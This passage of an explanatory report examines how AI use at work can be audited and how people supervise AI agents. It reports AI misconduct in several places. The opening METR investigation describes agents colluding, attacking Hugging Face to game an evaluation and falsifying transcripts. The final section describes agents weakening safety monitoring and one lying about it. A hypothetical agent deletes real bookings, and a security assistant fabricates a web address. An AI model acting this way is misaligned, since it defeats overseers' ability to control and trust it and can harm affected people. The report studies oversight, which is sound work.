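METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did this on an unusually large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators could use the same kinds of records when an employer's agent goes wrong, although these agents were not doing ordinary office work.

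Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and they spoke with nine researchers. They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their seven agreed questions were about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well the safeguards worked.

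The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. They also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Without the agents' written reasoning, someone who saw the attack might well have guessed that they wanted the answers.

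To check their records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that their set of transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. But the agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and roughly 7% contained false entries, all small and obvious tests. The investigators found no sign of more ambitious tampering, though successful tampering would be harder to find.

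There was far too much text for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one draft chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled the investigators. The investigators also misread evidence themselves, and until the third visit they thought that "PHASEONE", an agent's name, was a stage in a project.

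The rough number of agents involved is therefore much better established than their motives. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That finding deserves more caution because it depends on software biased in the agents' favor having noticed deception in very long transcripts. OpenAI also set the dates, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

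### Would opening the model help?

One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they joined in so readily. The transcripts were not enough to confirm this or rule it out. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access to a model's internals and to information about its development to answer questions about what happens inside it and how it came to behave as it does.

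One argument for giving auditors access to a system's internals is that it has far too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to choose a few, and their choices shape what they find. Outputs also don't show whether a problem comes from the model or from a filter around it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. With access to the internals, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, or train it a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

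Outputs cannot establish a cause inside the model, because different internal computations can give identical outputs on every case tried. For example, the gender gap in the council's tool has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned from care records that describe women's falls less directly, or the vendor may have added a filter that removes phrases that happen to appear more often in summaries about women. Either could produce the split of 24 to 6. The paired test does establish that changing the gender in the input caused the summaries to change. If the council can switch off its template and the gap disappears, it has also learned that the template contributes.

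Rare failures can be hard to detect from one organisation's use. Suppose the tool invents a suicide risk once in 10,000 summaries. A council that produces 300 summaries a month would expect one case about every three years, while a vendor with 500 such councils would expect 15 a month. Pooling the councils' incident reports would help a lot, provided that somebody notices the errors. It would not reveal a failure triggered only by a phrase that nobody has used yet.

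Access to a model's internals makes finding such a failure more likely but does not guarantee it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier cannot detect the user's politics anywhere in the model's internal representations, that is stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of neutral answers, though a better classifier might still succeed. The researchers acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that analysing a large model thoroughly was still an open challenge in 2024.

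*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. But the paper overstates the reliability of the results when it calls them "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, because some models can now recognise a test, and the version or settings an auditor tests may differ from those used at work.

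Ethnographers such as Angèle Christin and Stuart Geiger object that even complete access to a model would not explain what it does in an organisation. Geiger's *Beyond opening up the black box* (2017) draws on years as a volunteer editor and researcher at Wikipedia, where anyone can read much of the software. In one account, a composite of several real requests, a professor wants to correct awkward phrases in the article about them. Best practice is to register an account, post the proposed change on a discussion page and add a special code. A program called AnomieBot finds the code and adds the request to a queue, where an experienced editor may eventually consider it. The professor hears how much effort this takes and loses interest.

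Anyone who reads AnomieBot's fairly simple program can see which code it searches for, but not why Wikipedians want an experienced editor to approve the change, or that the process discourages newcomers. Geiger agrees that secret code hinders accountability, and adds that an organisation's customs can be just as hard for an outsider to see. Wikipedia is a good test of this argument because its code was already open. But the evidence is one veteran's account of one volunteer community, so it can't show how often customs matter more than code.

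The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to know how organisations use a system, and say auditors cannot practically assess its wider effects otherwise. The ethnographers are right that the model's weights would not explain why a social worker signs six drafts at half past five, or why the panel began to rank clients by summaries meant as memory aids. But Casper and colleagues are right that watching the social worker would not explain why the model leaves falls out of women's summaries, or reveal failures that have yet to occur.

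How much access the council needs therefore depends on what it has to decide. The paired test would justify suspending the tool, whatever caused the gap. The vendor would need to look inside the product to be confident that a repair would last. Neither the council's tests nor current methods for examining internals could prove that the tool would never again invent a suicide risk, even if the vendor promised this.

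## What do logs and finished work show about what people accept from AI?

Researchers can see what a worker accepted from an AI by comparing the AI's draft with the version the worker filed. This comparison doesn't rely on anyone's memory or require access to the model's internals, but it does require the drafts, which the office may not have kept.

For the council's summary tool, a researcher would match each unedited draft with the signed summary of the same visit, then mark what the social worker kept, cut, added or reversed. Reversals need careful reading because a one-word change, such as "able to manage the stairs" to "unable to manage the stairs", can give the care panel the opposite information.

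Software can do much of the matching between AI drafts and finished work. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the notes that University of California clinicians finalised. A program scored pairs of sentences for similarity, counting those that scored 97 or more as unchanged and those between 75 and 97 as rewritten. Draft sentences with no match counted as dropped, and final sentences with no match counted as added. Across 62,811 note sections, clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences, rewrote 52,542 and added 165,939. Some of the dropped and added sentences are probably heavy rewrites that the program failed to match.

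When clinicians rewrote text, they added hedges (words such as "likely" that express doubt) to 4,803 sections that had none and removed every hedge from 3,135. Their most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". The rewritten text had 49% more hedges than the original but was 43% longer, so hedges were hardly more frequent per word. The study's main comparison also leaves out hedges in dropped sentences.

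### Accepting a draft doesn't make it correct

Paired records show whether a worker kept or changed a draft, but not whether the draft was right.

| | The draft was right | The draft was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The worker kept it | The record is correct | The error enters the record, and is a joint failure if it does harm |
| The worker changed it | The change is a matter of style, or adds an error | The worker fixed the error, or replaced it with another |

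To tell the two columns apart, researchers need independent evidence, such as a recording of the visit or the findings of the colleague who reread the benefits files each evening.

Edits are also unreliable evidence of errors. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a model labels clinicians' edits to AI-drafted hospital discharge summaries. The model is told that clinicians may introduce new errors, add unsupported information or change only the style. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors reviewed AI answers to patients' questions. Of 84 revisions, 27 corrected something wrong or ambiguous, 43 added missing or context-specific information and 63 cut redundant details, and some did more than one of these. A simple count of edits would not distinguish dangerous mistakes from excessive length.

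People also differ greatly in how much they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified a group of heavy editors who probably restructured whole drafts and a very small group who changed almost nothing. A low editing rate doesn't prove that the drafts are good, because a hurried clinician may also leave a draft unchanged.

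### Fourteen months in a security operations centre

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computer networks for break-ins. Security software raises an alert when it detects a suspicious pattern, and an analyst then gathers evidence and decides whether the threat is real. Most alerts are harmless. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied a centre at a large university through 14 months of participant observation. Two doctoral students trained as analysts, worked regular shifts alongside staff and kept field notes.

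The researchers found that analysts spent much of their time copying values from one system into another, so they built an AI agent, the Companion, to do that part of the job. It reads the ticket for an alert, searches the centre's logs, looks up internet addresses and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't block traffic or close a ticket. An analyst files the final report and is responsible for it.

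For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to experienced analysts, who could choose when to use it. By the end of July 2026, six analysts had used it on 108 tickets, although three of them accounted for 100 of those tickets. The researchers had the Companion's full logs and the centre's ticketing records, so they could compare every draft with the report the analyst filed. They applied 30 codes, such as "Analyst added text".

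Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 reports (91%), and in 35 of those they copied it essentially word for word. They kept the verdict in 72 tickets (67%) and the recommended action in 74 (69%).

Measuring only shared wording would have missed much of this disagreement. In 20 tickets, analysts pasted in nearly the whole draft and changed only the recommendation. The typical report of these scored 97.9% on the researchers' measure of text reuse. Even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because they mentioned the same addresses and device names as the draft.

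The 69% figure for recommended actions also overstates agreement. The Companion judged 38 alerts benign and recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to reject. On the other 70, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times and changed it to no action 34 times. In two of those 34, someone had already taken the recommended action.

The verdicts compare as follows:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
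|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

When analysts changed a verdict, they chose a milder one in 34 of 36 cases. That may well be good judgement, since most alerts are harmless. But if they were wrong to overrule the Companion, they would usually have missed a break-in.

In seven tickets, the Companion called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. Banstola and colleagues found one clear AI error among them. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some malware also uses such sites, so the alert included a link to a known malware sample as background. The Companion reported the sample as though it were on the computer. The researchers considered the other six judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation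 when the traffic matched a malicious pattern, and in four of those the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

The researchers had no independent check on the tickets where the Companion and the analyst agreed, so one error in seven is not the Companion's error rate. Analysts also read the draft before deciding, so their agreement is weak evidence that the draft was right. If one of the 38 alerts that both called benign was a real break-in, its record would look like the others.

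The logs are better evidence about invented facts, because they contain everything the Companion's searches returned. On one ticket, the Companion cited a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but one case is weak evidence for that. More reassuringly, the coders, who could compare drafts with search results, recorded no other fabrication in the 108 tickets.

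### How well did the coders agree?

Two people could reasonably disagree about whether an analyst had reused "some" of a draft or rewritten it. To test their coding, the two researchers used 30 tickets to agree on definitions, then coded the other 78 separately. Each ticket had 30 codes, so each researcher made 2,340 yes-or-no decisions. They agreed on 2,322, or 99.2%.

Raw agreement is misleading here because most codes don't apply to most tickets. If a careful coder ticks one box in eight, a second coder who does no work and ticks none will still agree with the first on 87.5% of the boxes.

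Cohen's kappa, which the study of workplace incidents also used, corrects for this. Chance agreement in its formula is how often the coders would agree if each ticked boxes at random but at their usual rate:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

For the bored coder, both kinds of agreement are 87.5%, so kappa is 0. Banstola and colleagues report a kappa of 0.965. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

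*1 − chance agreement = (1 − observed agreement) ÷ (1 − kappa) = 0.0077 ÷ 0.035 = 0.22*

Chance agreement was therefore about 78%. Random ticking would have produced about 514 disagreements, but the researchers had only 18, or 3.5% as many. The 78% figure also implies that they ticked roughly one box in eight, or nearly four codes per ticket.

This is excellent agreement overall, but the figure pools all 30 codes, including easy ones such as whether a screenshot appears in the report, so agreement on a rare code could still be poor. Suppose each coder finds a code in two of the 78 tickets, but only one of those tickets is the same. They agree on 76 tickets, or 97%, but kappa for that code is only 0.49. A separate kappa for deleted uncertainty would be more useful to a safety researcher than the overall figure.

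Kappa also can't reveal a bias that both coders share. The researchers had built the Companion and worked beside its users, so they may have read ambiguous cases in the same favourable way.

### Three tickets before the screenshots

The Companion's first reports gave its search results as text. Analysts were reluctant to rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model couldn't fabricate these screenshots the way it could fabricate text about a search result.

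Median text reuse was 50% in the three tickets before this change and 96.7% in the 105 tickets after it. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later tickets. Banstola and colleagues conclude that people adopt a tool more readily when they can quickly verify its output.

That is plausible, but three tickets are a weak baseline. One of the three reports reused nearly the whole draft, and the other two scored about as low as reports written from scratch. After the change, about a quarter of reports still scored below 75%. If that had been the rate all along, there would have been about a 15% chance that two or more of the first three scored that low. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive.

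How often analysts used the Companion is better evidence. They gave it almost none of the centre's tickets in the first four weeks, but 47.9% in the last four. The researchers also noticed a change in attitude as soon as the screenshots appeared. But analysts were getting used to the tool during the same months, and some were rewriting its standing instructions to suit themselves. Median reuse was 98.2% under instructions written by analysts, compared with 69.8% under the original ones.

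Custom instructions could also make comparing drafts with reports less informative. If an analyst told the Companion never to express doubt, the draft would contain no expressions of doubt for the analyst to remove, and the records would show complete acceptance.

A genuine screenshot can still support a wrong conclusion. In the malware error, the Companion looked up a real page about a real malware sample. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine but unrelated to the computer under investigation.

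### Twenty-six deleted doubts

In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. Fifteen of these alerts were of the type raised when a device on the university network connects to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that lets people reach a computer on a private network from outside.

Banstola and colleagues attribute the deletions to the analysts' local knowledge. Students at the university run their own devices, and setting up a tunnel is ordinary there, but the Companion had no way to look this up. If they are right, the analysts corrected an overcautious draft and kept a pointless warning out of the records.

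The analysts may also have deleted a warning that mattered. According to one such alert, attackers use these tunnels to control computers remotely, and the centre should confirm that the traffic is legitimate. The analysts cannot confirm this just from knowing that most tunnels on campus are harmless.

How much this matters depends on how often the tunnels are malicious. If one in 1,000 is, the chance of at least one attack among the 15 is about 1.5%. If one in 50 is, the chance is 26% (1 − 0.98¹⁵), even though an analyst who called every tunnel benign would be right 98% of the time. Analysts may not learn from experience which rate is closer to the truth, because an attack that nobody investigates looks like another harmless tunnel.

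Deleting the doubt also affects future readers of the report. A colleague investigating the same device a month later would find a benign verdict and no sign that it was ever in doubt.

Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring outside analysts to redo some tickets, which could help decide between these explanations. To test the deletions, the researchers should show the new analysts the original evidence but not the Companion's draft or the filed report. They should also mix the 26 tickets with others, so that the analysts can't guess which are in dispute, and tell half of the analysts what activity is normal on the campus network. If only that half call the tunnels harmless, local knowledge probably explains the original decisions.

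That knowledge could still be wrong. Someone would also have to ask each device's owner about the tunnel and search later logs for signs of an attack. The analysts were right to call the tunnels harmless if the owners recognised them, but if several owners did not, the analysts deleted warnings they should at least have checked by phone. Even if all 26 alerts proved harmless, attacks could still make up as much as about 11% of similar alerts, so the centre would need to check several hundred to be reasonably sure that attacks were rare.

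People don't always edit toward certainty. When clinicians in Zhou and colleagues' study changed how certain the text sounded, they more often made it less certain. The difference may come partly from the type of document, since an analyst has to close a ticket, while a doctor can leave a diagnosis open until the next appointment.

### What AI companies can see

Banstola and colleagues had both the AI's drafts and the finished reports, but only for 108 tickets. A company that runs a popular chatbot has millions of conversations but usually doesn't have the finished work.

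Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a tool for studying these conversations in *Clio* (2024) and has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how it works. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It converts each open-ended answer into numbers that represent its meaning, groups similar answers and has Claude describe each group.

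The software drops groups with too few conversations or users. A model also checks each description for personal details, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries. Researchers receive the descriptions and counts without reading any conversations.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups used the tool to study their own questions. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. A pattern that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 would appear about 250 times in that sample, but probably not at all in 108 tickets. Large samples also make it possible to compare many kinds of work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), for instance, compared tasks and scientific fields across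 207,000 research sessions.

Shao and colleagues found that people usually reworked Claude's output during the conversation. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial, private tasks and 13% of those about the highest-stakes tasks, such as legal and financial decisions. They reworked it in 46% of conversations about trivial tasks, 60% of those about consequential ones, and 52% of those with the highest stakes, where more people asked Claude to explain its answer.

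The researchers interpret that last result in two ways. In one passage, they write that people examine high-stakes output most closely before relying on it. In another, they worry that people who try to understand the output instead of changing or criticising it may be exercising weaker oversight. Both interpretations fit the counts, because a person who asks for an explanation might then check the answer against a contract, or might accept it because the explanation sounds convincing.

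The classifications are also uncertain, despite the large sample. For each question, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten public conversations. They revised the questions' wording until agreement rose from 56% to 100% on those same conversations, which does not show how well the questions work on new ones. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well on the public conversations produced misleading categories on Claude data, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations.

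Anthropic's own tests found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. But those tests covered conversation topics, not judgements about how people or models behaved. The descriptions also tend to exaggerate problems. For example, ordinary legal guidance might be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use the size of these groups to measure how often harm occurs.

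Even a perfect classifier would miss what people do after they leave the chat. Shao and colleagues note that users may edit Claude's output later, so the true rate of unmodified use is probably lower than their figures. In the security study, analysts sent the Companion a further message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, but they struck out its recommendation on 34. At least 17 of those 34 conversations therefore contained no sign of an objection.

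Data on checking have the same problem. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) lists 24 behaviors that indicate skilled AI use, but 13 of them, such as being honest about AI's role in the work, happen outside the conversation. In 9,830 conversations from January 2026, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude produced something like a document or an app. They may have trusted polished work too much, or they may have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague. Providers' records of when users approve or interrupt an AI agent have a similar limit.

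Surveys can fill part of this gap. In June, Anthropic (2026) linked usage data to survey answers from about 9,700 people, who reported how AI had affected their work. But these answers are self-reports, so they have the same weaknesses as the Copilot surveys. The sample also overrepresented people in computing and management.

The outside groups' data included no conversations from Anthropic's business plans, Team and Enterprise, so it may be of little use for learning about systems that employers have officially adopted. The finished work made with those systems is usually in the employer's files. If the council's tool ran on a provider's model, the provider might have the draft that left out a client's fall, but it would need the council's signed summary to find out whether the social worker had put the fall back in.

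## How do people supervise AI agents in practice?

A researcher can compare a summary tool's draft with the version somebody signs. An AI agent may also run commands, change files, search databases and send messages, sometimes for a long time, and some of these actions leave no trace in the finished work.

Suppose a programmer at the council asks an agent to fix home-care scheduling software that keeps dropping appointments on public holidays. The agent opens forty files, one of which contains the password to the client database. It deletes a batch of bookings that look like leftover test data but belong to real clients, then changes six lines of code. The programmer is on a video call throughout. Afterwards she reads the six lines closely, finds them correct and accepts them. A researcher who compared the agent's code with the code she accepted would see careful oversight and miss the deleted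 bookings.

Many runs are too short for the user to leave and do something else. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the typical turn (the time from when the agent starts working until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

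### Records of unwatched work

Many agents ask for approval before certain actions. A log of these prompts records what the person saw and chose, but not what they understood. Most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine but allows any code in the file to run. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little.

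A user's refusal can be just as hard to interpret. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the agent's whole approach, because an agent that is only refused a command may try to do the same thing another way.

Screen recordings show how long a prompt stayed open and whether the person looked at the file it mentioned. They miss anything the agent does out of sight, so researchers also need the action history, a timed list of the commands the agent ran and the files it touched. In a replay interview, the researcher plays back part of the recording soon after the session and asks what the person knew and expected then. The recording helps people remember, but they may still make up a reason for a click they barely thought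 about. "What did you think this command would do?" is a better question than "Why did you approve it?" because the researcher can compare the answer with the action history.

At the council, the action history would show that the agent deleted the bookings at 10:14. The prompt log would show that the programmer had approved all database commands for the session at 10:02, and the recording would show that she then switched to her call. Only the interview could reveal that she thought the agent was working on a copy of the database. Requiring her to watch more closely might not have helped, since she would have seen the deletion and thought it harmless.

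### Limits, plans and shortcuts

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve were the researchers' colleagues at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers identified four forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | What developers did | Difficulties |
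|---|---|---|
| Advance limits | Listed things the agent must never delete, or wrote standing instructions for a project | Many relied on default settings and felt they had little control |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | It was hard to know how much detail the agent needed |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at the agent's log or written reasoning | Correcting an agent midway often failed, so some stopped it and started again |
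| Later review | Read the changes and ran tests | Unfamiliar code took effort to understand, and every fix meant another review |

Developers rarely monitored agents live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not hold for agents that run for hours.

Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward, and they had found ways to shorten that review. Some assumed the agent had followed its plan. Others skimmed summaries, or took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they knew little about, where they were least able to spot a mistake. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

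Using tests to check an agent's work is a reasonable way to save time, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A test that checks whether Christmas Day visits appear in the council's schedule would pass even if the agent had deleted every booking for the following week. If the agent also writes the tests, they can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. One developer suggested that people should take full responsibility for the tests and ignore the code. That might be enough to check the code, but it would not reveal that the agent had read a password while writing it.

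Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code agents produce. The interviews are good evidence that developers take these shortcuts, but they can't show how many errors get through as a result, because nobody checked the code.

Setting limits beforehand isn't obviously safer either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules written in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action did, but people also explicitly approved most of the overreach.

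### Forty minutes with a shared screen

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched developers at work instead of relying on their descriptions of it. Nineteen developers brought tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs in trading software, and worked with the agents they normally used. They shared their screens and thought aloud for about 40 minutes, then spent half an hour drawing a diagram of how they supervised the agent.

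The researchers started from engineer Thomas Sheridan's framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots. Its stages are plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. With coding agents, the plan usually also served as the instructions, so teaching came later, when developers corrected finished work. They also treated review as a separate stage from monitoring. Many recorded what they learned in files to guide the agent next time.

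The developers also described a stage that isn't in Sheridan's framework. Park and colleagues call it "Wait". While the agent worked, some people planned another task or supervised a second agent, and one watched YouTube. Some alternated between waiting and monitoring. One would read the agent's output for a while, do something else, then come back and stop the agent if something seemed badly wrong.

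The developers were probably more attentive than usual because they were being watched and had to talk. They also drew their diagrams after the researchers had explained Sheridan's framework, which may have influenced the stages they chose. Neither problem would have led them to invent a waiting stage, so its existence is a more convincing finding than the exact number of stages. The sessions can't show how long people usually wait, or what they miss while waiting.

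Park and colleagues then analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, choosing threads with a lot of material about supervision. Some developers described agents that ran for days. Others had delegated much of the supervision to models, for example by having one company's model review the work of another's and send back corrections until the reviewing model approved the result. A developer in this arrangement may see only the final version, so a field researcher sitting beside them would miss most of the checking. The researcher would need the messages between the agents to find out which problems the reviewer had raised and which it had let pass.

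### Checking the code but not the actions

The council's programmer read the code carefully but paid little attention to what the agent did. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers in August and September 2026 to find out how common this is. They received 583 submissions, many of them incomplete, duplicated or suspiciously fast, and kept 203. They asked separately about reviewing code and about approving seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands.

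About half of the developers (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Each group had only about 100 people, so the true rate among careful reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points lower to 7 points higher than among other developers. Reviewing code carefully therefore doesn't guarantee careful approval of actions, though the two may be modestly related.

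Across the whole sample, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This figure may overstate the problem, because quickly approving one type is enough to count, and some quick approvals are sensible, such as letting an agent look up public documentation. For individual types, the share ranged from 36% for using the internet or connected tools to 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, where quick approval is harder to justify.

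Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey at one point in time can't show whether the awareness or the lighter review came first, and developers who give agents more freedom may see more go wrong.

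Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to let agents take several of the riskiest types of action without checking them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so many teams may not review what an agent did after it finishes.

More than half (57%) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which seems to conflict with Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, where live monitoring was rare. Agents and habits may have changed in the year between the two studies. But someone who glances at the screen every few minutes could also truthfully say in a survey that they watch the output, then tell an interviewer that they rarely monitor it. Self-reports about vigilance deserve some caution, since developers in METR's productivity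 study misjudged whether AI had saved them time.

In the survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained about 2%. A researcher with time for ten sessions would therefore probably learn more about autonomy by observing ten developers than by observing one developer doing ten kinds of task.

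### Justified trust or falling vigilance?

As people gain experience with agents, they let the agents do more without asking. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

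Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may be right to trust the agent, because they have seen what it does well. A more worrying explanation is that people tire of prompts and stop reading them. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

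The interruptions suggest that experienced users still supervise their agents, but they are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, the most common (32%) was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. A user could often interrupt for these reasons and never notice a leaked password. The comparison also covers only people who had signed up since September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in about five months was a very heavy user, and may have been keen on automation from the start.

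Evidence from code review is ambiguous too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects during 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part, and comments on particular lines fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approvals of human-written code did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

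Yu and colleagues favour habituation, arguing that reviewers with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it just as thoroughly. However, reviewers who find fewer faults also have less to comment on, so better code could explain both changes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) avoids that problem by using a request that nobody should have approved. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

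This is the best evidence here of falling vigilance, but it has limits. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. A decline within one session also doesn't explain a change in habits over hundreds of sessions. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, auto mode, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

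Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which is more informative. They evidently do object when they have something readable to assess, though they may also reject plans as a matter of taste.

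People can have more reason to trust an AI agent even as they watch it less closely. Suppose the council's programmer gets 1,000 requests from her agent in January and another 1,000 in June, after an update, and never blocks a safe request.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful requests she blocks | 10 | 1 |
| Share of all requests she approves | 99% | 99.9% |
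| Harmful actions that go ahead | 10 | 4 |

Her catch rate has dropped from 50% to 20%, but fewer harmful actions go ahead because the agent has improved. Researchers couldn't detect either change from the approval rate alone. To tell the two apart, someone would have to judge a sample of the agent's actions without knowing which ones she had approved. Even then, one catch out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 70%, so researchers would need to pool data from many programmers or many months.

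They could also plant harmless but dangerous-looking requests at random points in people's ordinary work, with the users' prior consent. If experienced users caught as many as they did when they were new, rising approval rates would look much more like justified trust. Measuring the time spent on each prompt would help less, because an expert may recognise a safe command in a second.

Another test is whether people automate selectively. Someone with well-founded trust should let an agent read ordinary files freely but still look closely before it deletes anything. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had allowed it to run any command, and another 43% had set rules that were almost as broad. That doesn't look very selective, although some of them may not have realised how much their rules allowed. Researchers could check this by asking them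 to predict what a rule permits.

Future figures on automatic approval will be harder to interpret because, in August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Someone who never opens the settings now runs the agent without approving each action, whether or not they trust it. Researchers studying trust would have to look at people who change the default, or compare offices with different defaults.

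### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Supervision also depends on records that the agent may be able to affect. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, while doing internal coding work, had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). One of them then wrongly told its user that it had not done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

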